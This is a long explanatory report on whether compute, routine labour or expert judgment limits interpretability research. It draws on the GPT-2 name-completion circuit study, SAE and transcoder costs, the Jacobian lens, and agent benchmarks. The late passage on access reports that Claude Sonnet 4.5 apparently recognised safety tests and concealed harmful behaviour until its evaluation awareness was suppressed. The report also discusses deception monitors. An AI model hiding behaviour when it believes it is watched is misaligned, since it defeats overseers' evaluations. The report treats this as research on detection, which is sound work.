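# Compute and human judgment as bottlenecks in interpretability research

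## What are the steps of an interpretability study, and when is one a bottleneck?

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. It is needed because developers design a training process, which then sets a vast number of internal values that nobody chose or can simply read. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and in almost all cases do not. This worries safety researchers because tests of a model's outputs can miss deception or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. They hope that examining the internals will catch some of what such tests miss.

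Interpretability studies have taken a lot of manual effort. AI agents, meaning language models that plan, run code and act on the results over many steps, can now do some of it. How much this speeds up a whole study depends on whether the study was limited by computing power (compute), by a shortage of people to write and run the code, or by a shortage of people who can judge what the results mean.

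### What researchers look at, and with what tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. To compute the logits, the model first computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

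Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write one layer (leaving out a rescaling step) as

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information at one token. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each token in the text so far (how strongly it "attends" to that token) and copies information from the heavily weighted ones. Since layers only add to the stream, a researcher can ask what any single head contributed.

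Individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret because the same number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. If φ is such a direction and h the activations, φᵀh measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Some concepts are not represented this way, and Barez and colleagues treat the description as a useful approximation. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out one task.

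Researchers commonly use two tools to find information in a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the input that the researcher has chosen beforehand, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without the researcher having to choose a property first. It is a small network that approximates the activations h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and almost all entries of z are zero. Standard training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features. The directions have no names, so a person or another model has to work out what each one stands for, usually from the texts that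 activate it most.

Other tools change the activations and so give causal evidence. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, replaces one component's activation with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes. In steering, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that found a direction in chat models that helps cause them to refuse harmful requests.

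### Four steps, and one study that contains them all

The work in an interpretability study falls into four steps:

- **Hypothesis generation:** proposing what a model or one of its components might be doing.
- **Stimulus design:** writing the inputs, including contrasting ones, that can separate rival hypotheses.
- **Experimentation:** writing and running the code that measures or alters a model's internals.
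- **Interpretation:** deciding what the measurements show and how far the conclusion extends.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a classic example. It studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. The later steps all use this lead, called the logit difference, as their measure.

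Their starting hypothesis was a three-step procedure: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. They chose the task partly because it has such a readable procedure.

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them from a list of 100 first names and hand-made lists of places and objects. Every filler was one token long, so that positions lined up between sentences. The contrasting set used the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats and no answer is right. This set matters for one way of switching off a head, which is to replace its output with its average over a set of sentences. If they had averaged over the ordinary sentences, a head that signals "some name occurs twice" would have kept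 its signal, because every ordinary sentence repeats a name. Averaging over the three-name sentences removes that signal.

The main experiment used a refined form of activation patching, which the researchers called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence and on its three-name counterpart and stored the activations. Then they reran the ordinary sentence with one head's output taken from the three-name run, holding all other heads at their original values so that the change could affect the output only directly. They did this for every head, averaging each result over more than 200 sentence pairs. Three heads in the late layers stood out because patching any of them greatly reduced the logit difference.

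These heads attended mostly to "Mary", which suggested the narrower hypothesis that they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this by passing names through each head's weights and checking whether the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They named these heads the Name Mover Heads and worked backwards from them. Four heads in the middle layers turned the Name Movers' attention away from "John". Earlier heads, active at the second "John", detected the repetition.

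At this point the original sentences were no longer enough. The four middle heads might be passing on "avoid the name John" or "avoid the place where the repeated name first stood", and in an ordinary sentence both instructions point at the same word. So Wang and colleagues wrote new sentences that pulled the two apart, by swapping the positions of the names, replacing the names, or both. They took the four heads' outputs on these sentences and patched them into the run on the original sentence. The logit differences came out as follows (a negative value means that the model now prefers "John"):

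| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the results, and position has the stronger effect. The results fit the formula 2.31p + 0.99t with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Here p is 1 for an original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal.

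To check for missing parts, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else or very little, had taken over the copying. The team added eight of these Backup Name Movers to the circuit. They guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

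The final circuit had 26 heads in seven classes, and interpreting it was the hard part. With everything outside the circuit knocked out, 87% of the logit difference remained, but a smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well, so a high score on this measure does not show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, which checks whether the circuit and the whole model still behave alike after removing the same heads from both. The circuit passed for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but failed for sets that an algorithm chose to make the gap as large as possible. Those gaps reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and made no obvious sense. The MLP layers also remained unexplained, although the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first are knocked out.

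The explanation did make one correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The study seems to have found heads responsible for much of the model's performance on the task, roughly by the proposed procedure, but it did not fully explain the behavior.

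It was also an easy case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused the task for convenience, citing a single-token answer that is simple to score and templates that vary in controlled ways. Sharkey and colleagues call the habit of choosing such tasks "streetlight interpretability" and warn that it makes interpretability look easier than it is for an arbitrary behaviour.

### How the steps relate to the phases of a project

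In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had by then supervised more than 20 papers, divides research differently, into four phases. In ideation, a researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, the researcher may not have a hypothesis yet and runs many small experiments to gain information quickly. In understanding, the researcher tests specific hypotheses. In distillation, the researcher compresses the findings into a few claims, with evidence strong enough to convince a sceptical reader.

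Nanda's phases are based on how much the researcher already knows, while the four steps are kinds of work, and most phases include several of them. Exploration includes many experiments run without a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues' sweep over all heads was partly such an experiment, since they came up with the idea of a name-copying head only after using the sweep to identify three heads to examine. Distillation is mostly interpretation, but researchers often discover during the write-up that an experiment is missing. Choosing the problem counts here as part of hypothesis generation, though it is arguably a bigger decision than choosing any single hypothesis.

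Sharkey and colleagues divide a study in a third way, into decomposing a network, describing what its parts do, and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, the researcher goes back and improves the decomposition or the description. Nanda likewise expects researchers to return to exploration when a hypothesis proves ill-posed or a result looks odd. The 2022 study returned to earlier steps at least twice, once for the position signal and once for the backup heads. Neither scheme treats writing inputs as a separate stage. It should be one when the question is what agents can take over, because an agent might run every experiment correctly on sentences that cannot distinguish between two hypotheses.

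### A test for bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed up the whole study most. One way to find it is to compare how much sooner the study would finish with twice the compute, twice the routine labour, or twice the expert judgment.

Suppose a study takes ten weeks: one waiting for computations (compute), five writing and running code (labour), and four deciding what to try and what to believe (judgment). If doubling an input halves the time spent on it, doubling compute shortens the study to 9.5 weeks, doubling judgment to 8, and doubling labour to 7.5, so labour is the bottleneck. If agents then cut the coding time from five weeks to one, the study takes six weeks. Doubling labour would now save only half a week, while doubling judgment would save two, so judgment is the bottleneck, even though it still takes four weeks.

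In real studies, the inputs can partly replace each other. With enough compute, a team can patch every head instead of guessing which ones matter. Judgment is also hard to double, since a second expert must first learn the project and may disagree with the first. And the test only makes sense if the standard of evidence stays fixed, because a team can finish any study early by dropping checks.

Wang and colleagues left out several checks on the repetition-detecting heads "due to time constraints", including a closer look at the weights of those heads. They had already worked out what to check and how, so they probably lacked labour. More compute would have helped little with the main sweep, which comes to roughly 29,000 patched runs (144 heads times 200 sentence pairs) of a small model. An exhaustive completeness test would need far more compute, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67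 million subsets. Each additional head doubles that number, so twice the compute would let the search cover a circuit just one head larger. The search they did run used far less compute and still found failures that they could not make sense of, so there they lacked ideas. The paper gives no record of hours, so these conclusions are inferences from what the team did and left undone.

### Labour and judgment

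Routine labour and human judgment are easy to confuse because the same person supplies both in most studies. A task can be treated as labour if the researcher could write instructions complete enough for a competent stranger to carry it out and check the result. Judgment covers the remaining decisions about what to study, which evidence counts and what to believe. Every step of the 2022 study includes both.

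| Step | Routine labour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | Ranking heads by their effect on the output | Guessing that the top heads copy names |
| Stimulus design | Filling 15 templates with names and objects | Seeing that ordinary sentences cannot separate name from position |
| Experimentation | Patching each head and plotting the results | Choosing to knock out all the Name Movers together |
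| Interpretation | Computing the scores for the finished circuit | Deciding how far a failed test weakens the claim |

Agents may take over the work in the left column but not the right. If so, they would speed up a study a lot at first, then less and less as decisions took up more of the remaining time. Any competent assistant could have reported the 5% fall after the knockout, but it was harder to recognise that the fall meant the circuit was missing parts, rather than dismiss it as a bug or a nuisance. Nanda counts this ability to tell interesting anomalies from boring ones as part of "research taste", along with designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses.

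Steps can move between the columns over time. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards by hand, choosing at each stage where to look next. A year later, Conmy and colleagues published Automatic Circuit Discovery, which made this search mostly a matter of compute. Their algorithm tests a model's connections one after another and discards those whose effect falls below a set threshold. But Sharkey and colleagues note that such algorithms find the relevant parts for a task that someone has already defined, and do not determine what those parts do.

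Many researchers who automate interpretability treat manual analysis as the bottleneck, and Barez and colleagues list this as one of the approach's assumptions. In the workflow they propose, machines extract, rank and explain candidate features and circuits, while people set the scope, audit a sample of the explanations, investigate failures and draw the conclusions. They recommend this division of work but leave open how well an agent would do the human part.

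### Why the answer depends on the goal

Some researchers want a full account of a model's mechanisms, while others want a tool that catches one kind of misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues call these the ambitious and pragmatic orientations, and the marginal test can give different results for them.

A full account of a model has to cover everything it does. The 2022 study needed 26 heads, several purpose-built sets of sentences and a new patching method to explain most of one behaviour, on one type of sentence, in a model far smaller than those at the frontier. Repeating that for thousands of behaviours would take far more labour and, in large models, so much more compute that Barez and colleagues describe fine-grained analysis as sometimes intractable. If a person has to interpret every circuit, human judgment becomes a bottleneck too.

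A detection tool can skip most of this work. According to Sharkey and colleagues, monitoring for a single kind of behaviour may only require understanding the model on a narrow range of inputs, and shallow descriptions may be enough. Their example is a method that cannot distinguish features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. The method explains deception poorly, but it may still be useful as an alarm because it flags both. Steering can also be useful without a full explanation. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppresses its awareness of being evaluated. They could then see how the model behaves without that awareness, without having to explain how it arises.

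For such a tool, interpretation only involves measuring how many cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Judgment is needed in stimulus design instead, because someone must decide what counts as deception and whether the test cases resemble the ones that matter. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced its team's shift towards this kind of work, advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and adding complexity only when those fail. This keeps compute and labour low from the start.

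Supporters of the ambitious goal object that partial understanding cannot rule out a failure nobody thought to test for. If they are right, the pragmatic approach is faster partly because it answers a narrower question. A forecast based on how fast researchers can build detectors would then be too optimistic about how soon anyone could certify a model as safe.

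## Which parts of the work need large amounts of compute?

Most individual experiments on a model's internals need very little compute. Building a dictionary of features for a whole model takes a lot, and dictionaries that span many layers take the most.

The arithmetic for the main patching sweep in the 2022 study of GPT-2 small would take less than a second on an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. A model performs about 2 × parameters × tokens operations to process text, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the sweep involved about 29,000 runs on sentences of roughly 20 tokens, for a total of about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. An H100 performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at half its peak speed, the efficiency that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its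 compute estimates.

The same sweep on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model from 2024 with 42 layers of 16 heads, would take under two minutes. Collecting activations for a probe takes about 36 seconds per million tokens. Patching combinations of components takes much more compute. Gemma 2 9B has about 225,000 pairs of heads, and testing every pair of heads on 200 sentence pairs would take about nine H100-hours. Because each patch needs its own run of the model, researchers often use attribution patching instead. This method uses gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each activation changes) to estimate the effects of many patches at once. The estimates are less exact, but they keep this kind of work practical on a single chip.

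### The cost of one sparse autoencoder

Three formulas cover most of the cost of an SAE:

- Training the SAE takes about 6 × SAE parameters × tokens operations. Two of the six come from running the SAE forwards and four from working out how to adjust its parameters.
- Collecting the activations takes about 2 × model parameters × tokens operations, because the model only has to run forwards.
- Storing them takes tokens × activation width × bytes per number × sites. The width is the count of numbers in one activation, and a site is one place in the model where the researcher records activations.

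One example is an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on activations from 8 billion tokens at one site in Gemma 2 9B. Each activation is a vector of 3,584 numbers. The SAE needs one set of weights to detect the features and another to reconstruct the activations from them.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAE size | 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 | 0.94 billion parameters |
| Training the SAE | 6 × 0.94 billion × 8 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations |
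| Collecting activations | 2 × 9 billion × 8 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Storing them at 4 bytes per number | 8 billion × 3,584 × 4 × 1 | 115 terabytes |

Collection and training together take 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 105 H100-hours. This costs about $210 at $2 per H100-hour, the price that *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly developed language model, uses for its own training costs. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion, or 4.3 × 10²³ operations. Producing the SAE therefore takes about 0.04% of the compute used to train the model.

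The training formula agrees well with a measured run. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google design, processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE of this size in 45 milliseconds at 50.8% of peak speed. That works out to about 2.25 × 10¹³ operations, and the formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³. At this pace the whole run would take about a day.

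Training an SAE takes even less compute with fewer tokens and features. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B*, a blog post about a hobby-scale project, describes using one consumer graphics card to collect activations from 50 million tokens and train a 16,384-feature SAE in about four hours. A student with a similar card can train an SAE for one layer of a mid-sized model, though an SAE trained on so little text may miss rarer concepts.

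### From one layer to the whole model

In the worked example, collecting the activations takes three times as much compute as training an SAE on them. One pass through the model can supply activations for every site, so a team training SAEs at many sites doesn't have to repeat the collection for each one. With four or more SAEs of this size, training takes more compute than collection.

Training SAEs across a whole model takes a large amount of compute. For Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on selected layers of the 27B model. The main release contained over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features in total, or over 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The team saved about 22.5 petabytes of activations and used over 20% of the compute used to train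 GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, which agrees with the figure of 20% of GPT-3's. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Training Gemma 2 9B took about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². The Gemma 2 9B total leaves out the compute used to produce distillation labels, the predictions of a larger model from which Gemma 2 9B learned. Including it would raise the total and lower the percentage.

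Much of the total comes from repeated training runs. The 131,072-feature SAEs on the 9B model cover 126 sites at about five sparsity levels each. By the formula, they account for 2.8 × 10²² operations, nearly half of the total. Researchers wanted several sparsity levels because there was no agreed measure of which SAE was best.

Storage was a separate problem. Lieberum and colleagues found that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them, though this depends on the model and the infrastructure. Storing them also let the team retrain SAEs at any time. But SAEs train so quickly that a single run on the 9B model had to read more than a gibibyte per second, and the team built shared servers to feed several runs at once. Without such engineering, a group with enough chips would have left many of them idle.

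Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. If those parameters were trained on about 8 billion tokens each, like most of the first suite, training took roughly 5 × 10²² operations. That would be about 2% of the compute used to train Gemma 3 27B and similar to the compute used for the first release, although the second stored five times as much data.

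### Dictionaries that span layers

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model but not how the model computed it. To study the computation, researchers use transcoders, which learn to produce an MLP layer's output from its input using a few features. Researchers can then substitute a transcoder for the layer and trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies.

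A cross-layer transcoder has many parameters because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and 1 billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 H100-hours. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,844 H100-hours. The training formula implies that the second transcoder has about 380 billion parameters, roughly forty times as many as Gemma 2 9B itself.

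| Work on Gemma 2 9B | Operations | H100-hours | Share of the model's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every head on 200 sentence pairs | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.03 | 0.00001% |
| One 131,072-feature SAE | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 105 | 0.04% |
| One cross-layer transcoder | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | 1.6% |
| All of Gemma Scope, including the 2B and 27B models | 6.5 × 10²² | 36,000 | 15% |

Once the transcoder is trained, tracing one prompt takes little compute. The amount grows in proportion to the number of active features, on the order of a hundred per token, and most of it goes to backward passes through the original model. The resulting graph still has hundreds of nodes after pruning, and a person may need hours to read it.

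More efficient code can considerably reduce the compute needed for training. Most features are inactive on any given token. Ameisen and colleagues say that software that skips inactive features could in principle cut the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but they had not implemented it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used such software in *Gemma Scope 2*, which made compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They also started their multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

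Inefficient code can also make a run take more compute than the formula predicts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on an open-source library, reports training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. That is about seven times what the formula gives at 50% efficiency. At the earlier price, the run would still cost only about $270, so academic groups can afford to work on small models even with inefficient software.

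Failed and exploratory runs add to the compute needed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a typical single-layer transcoder took about 3 hours on one H200, a chip with more memory than the H100. All the runs and parameter sweeps on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours, while five transcoders covering all the model's layers took only about 140. In evaluation, computing the activations for one set of probes took about 75 hours. A researcher who could guess good settings would have avoided much of this, so some of the demand for compute comes from not knowing which settings work.

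The paper's subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", which also raises doubts about whether training transcoders is worth the compute. Neurons are the MLP's own internal units, so using them requires no extra training. Ameisen and colleagues likewise expect useful results from tracing circuits through raw neurons, although they found that cross-layer transcoders gave clearer and smaller circuits.

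### The largest open models

For the largest open models, running the model takes more compute than training a dictionary on it. Most of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formulas should count only the active ones. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, and its main training used 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). That training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

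The interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on a version of this model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post from February 2026, describes how engineers modified fast serving software to record activations. They collected activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Ten eight-chip machines, each processing 14,000 tokens per second, finished in six hours, or 480 chip-hours. A simpler approach on the same machines would have taken closer to a week. The collection used about 1/15,000 as many operations as training the model.

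Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger. The *Kimi K3* model page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 93 layers of width 7,168. Training a 131,072-feature SAE on 8 billion tokens from one layer would take about 1.75 × 10²¹ operations, or nearly 1,000 H100-hours, with 95% of that spent collecting the activations. Training an SAE for every layer would take only about 5,600 H100-hours in total, because the layers can share the collection pass. At $2 an hour, the compute would cost around $11,000. Storing the activations from every layer at two bytes per number would take nearly 11 petabytes.

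A cross-layer transcoder would need much more compute. Anthropic's largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. A transcoder for Kimi K3 with the same number of features would have about 10 trillion parameters. Training it on the same number of tokens would take about 10²⁴ operations, or 550,000 H100-hours, if the software did not skip inactive features. That is about $1.1 million, and about a fifth of the chip-hours that *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists for training DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. Ideal software might reduce the total to tens of thousands of hours, but a transcoder of that size would still be a major engineering project. Compute is therefore a plausible bottleneck for someone who wants a full account of a frontier-sized model, but much less so for someone who wants features from one layer.

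### Sharing the fixed cost

If building a dictionary takes F GPU-hours and each study takes c to run, then n studies that share the dictionary use F/n + c each. For the 9B cross-layer transcoder, which took 3,844 H100-hours to build, a hundred studies would bring F/n down to about 38. If its builder releases it freely, users need only the c GPU-hours to run their own studies.

For an SAE, c is small. Detecting features with the 131,072-feature SAE adds about 5% to the compute needed to run Gemma 2 9B, so a million tokens still take less than a minute of H100 time. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope because the cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs had limited research outside industry. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest of which are a dense model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 35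 billion.

In one of the Qwen team's examples of using existing SAEs, a model given an English prompt unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer. The researchers ranked the features by how strongly they activated on the bad response, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. This took a few runs of the model and didn't require training a new SAE. The team also reused the SAEs to look for redundant test questions, classify toxic text and generate training data.

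A released dictionary fits only the model it was trained on and close relatives. McDougall and colleagues adapted their SAEs to chat versions of Gemma with brief further training, so a new version of a model doesn't always require training a dictionary from scratch. Adapting to bigger changes may be harder. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro in November, with a different attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). If models change every few months, fewer studies share each dictionary, and sharing saves less compute.

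### The Jacobian lens

A way to read activations with less compute became popular in 2026. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns an activation in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

The older logit lens does something similar by treating a middle layer as if it were the last one and converting its activations directly into scores for words. This often fails in early layers, which represent information differently. The J-lens first translates the activation into the final layer's terms, using a matrix

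J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same or a later token t′. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t would affect h_final,t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts, so the matrix reflects an activation's usual effect rather than its effect in one text. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result and convert it into word scores as the model normally does at its last layer.

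Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, applied the J-lens to Kimi K3 with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout although the model had not yet written it. An SAE could reveal the same concept, but only as an unnamed feature, whereas the J-lens produces words directly.

Building the lens requires one backward pass through the model for each number in the activation, on every prompt. This takes about 2 × model parameters × tokens per prompt × width × prompts operations. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's post on the lens's compute use, reports 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 medium, close to the 9.3 × 10¹⁶ the formula gives for prompts of 128 tokens. The estimate had largely settled after 100 prompts, which took 40 minutes on a small data-centre chip. For Gemma 2 9B, 1,000 prompts would take about 8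 × 10¹⁸ operations, or under five H100-hours at 50% efficiency, and the result covers every layer. One SAE for one layer takes over twenty times as much compute.

Actual costs vary widely:

| Model | Prompts | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | 40 | A laptop overnight |
| Inkling, about 950 billion parameters | 250 | About 300 H200-hours |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 14 | 592 B300-hours |

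The first two come from the release pages *jspace-lenses* and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, and the third from Fireworks AI. Per prompt, the Kimi K3 lens took about 36 times as many chip-hours as the Inkling lens, on newer chips. Kimi K3 is only about three times as large, so most of the gap probably comes from the software. Fourteen passages is also a small number compared with the 100 it took for the GPT-2 estimate to settle.

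Using the lens takes little compute if the researcher watches for particular words. On GPT-2 medium, scoring the whole vocabulary at one layer added 17% to the compute for each token, but watching 1,000 words across five layers added less than 2%. The same watch list on Kimi K3 would add only about 0.03%, because the rest of the model is much larger. With so little added compute, a company could monitor every response. Choosing the words and deciding when an alarm matters would be harder than running the monitor.

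The evidence on quality is mixed. *J-Lens*, a replication attempt, found that the new lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The engineer also found that the lens was weak at predicting the next token on GPT-2 medium, and fixed this with a small correction to the matrix. Both tests used small, old models, and predicting the next token is not quite the purpose of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues report that it revealed intermediate reasoning in much larger Claude models, but acknowledge that it misses concepts that take more than one token to write. In Fireworks AI's test on Qwen3.5-9B, it could not show "21" or "42" because that model splits each number into two tokens.

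Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) have since improved the method by grouping similar activations, fitting a matrix to each group, and giving little weight to groups with poor readouts. Their version found intermediate reasoning steps more reliably and still needs only one matrix per layer.

Other readouts also need little compute. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains small add-ons that let a model describe its own activations in words. Training one takes 4 to 6 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 9 to 15 hours on three A100s for models of about 70 billion. As building tools takes less compute, checking them takes up a larger share of the total. Evaluating these add-ons took about 136 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 50 to 80 for training them.

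These readouts reduce the need for SAEs when a researcher wants a quick idea of which concepts are active. They help much less with learning how the model computes those concepts, which still requires patching or transcoders. Demand for the dictionaries that need the most compute may therefore hardly fall, even as many more people run the readouts, which need little compute, on many more models.

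### Compute without access

All of these methods need a model's activations, and most also need its weights or gradients. Companies that sell access to closed models normally return only the text the models generate. Even with a thousand H100s, an outside researcher cannot fit a J-lens to Claude without permission to access its internals.

Gurnee and colleagues had that permission as Anthropic employees. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to recognise a safety test, their lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing these representations could make the model reveal harmful behaviour it had otherwise concealed. Outsiders can repeat the method on open models, using ready-made lenses such as those in the *Jacobian Lens* collection, but they cannot check the finding on Claude itself. Lieberum and colleagues similarly complained in 2024 that others could not easily build on several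 of the most ambitious SAEs because they were for proprietary models.

Researchers have permission to study open-weight models but don't always have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3's weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, more than twice the memory of a machine with eight standard H100s. A researcher may need only a few minutes of computation and still lack a machine that can hold the model. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced Goodfire's SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. Goodfire also released databases of example activations, because most independent researchers would struggle to run the model. Another option is to use shared services that host large open models and run researchers' experiments remotely.

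Researchers inside a frontier laboratory have the weights and suitable machines, and are limited by the share of chips the company gives them. Open models are good enough for outsiders to develop methods and learn how language models work in general. But to check a particular closed model for anything hidden, outside auditors would need the developer to give them access to its internals or run their experiments for them.

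## Can AI agents propose good hypotheses?

Proposing a hypothesis can mean guessing what a component does, for example that an attention head copies names, or choosing a question worth studying. AI agents now make fairly good guesses about components, and do so cheaply. There is less evidence on whether they can choose good questions, and most of it is discouraging.

### Guessing what a component does

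To score an agent's guesses, researchers need models in which they already know what every component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of such models, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Each model started as a short program, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A compiler turned the program into a transformer. Further training made the weights look more like an ordinary model's while keeping each step of the program in a known component.

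The benchmark has 84 of these small transformers, with 163 components in total. Khan and colleagues traced every component back to its step in the program, described its role and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the information at one position | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
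| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Router | Copies information from one position to another | 11 |

They left out two models that perform the name-completion task from the 2022 GPT-2 study, because an agent might simply recall the published answer.

An agent receives the list of components and five examples of inputs and outputs. It has to label and describe each component, then say what task the whole model performs. Khan and colleagues built an agent for this called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which works on one component at a time:

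- **Observe:** write and run code that records the component's activations or attention, and summarise the results.
- **Hypothesise:** propose what the component computes, which tokens it uses and what it passes on.
- **Validate:** design and run an intervention, such as activation patching, and decide whether the result supports the hypothesis.

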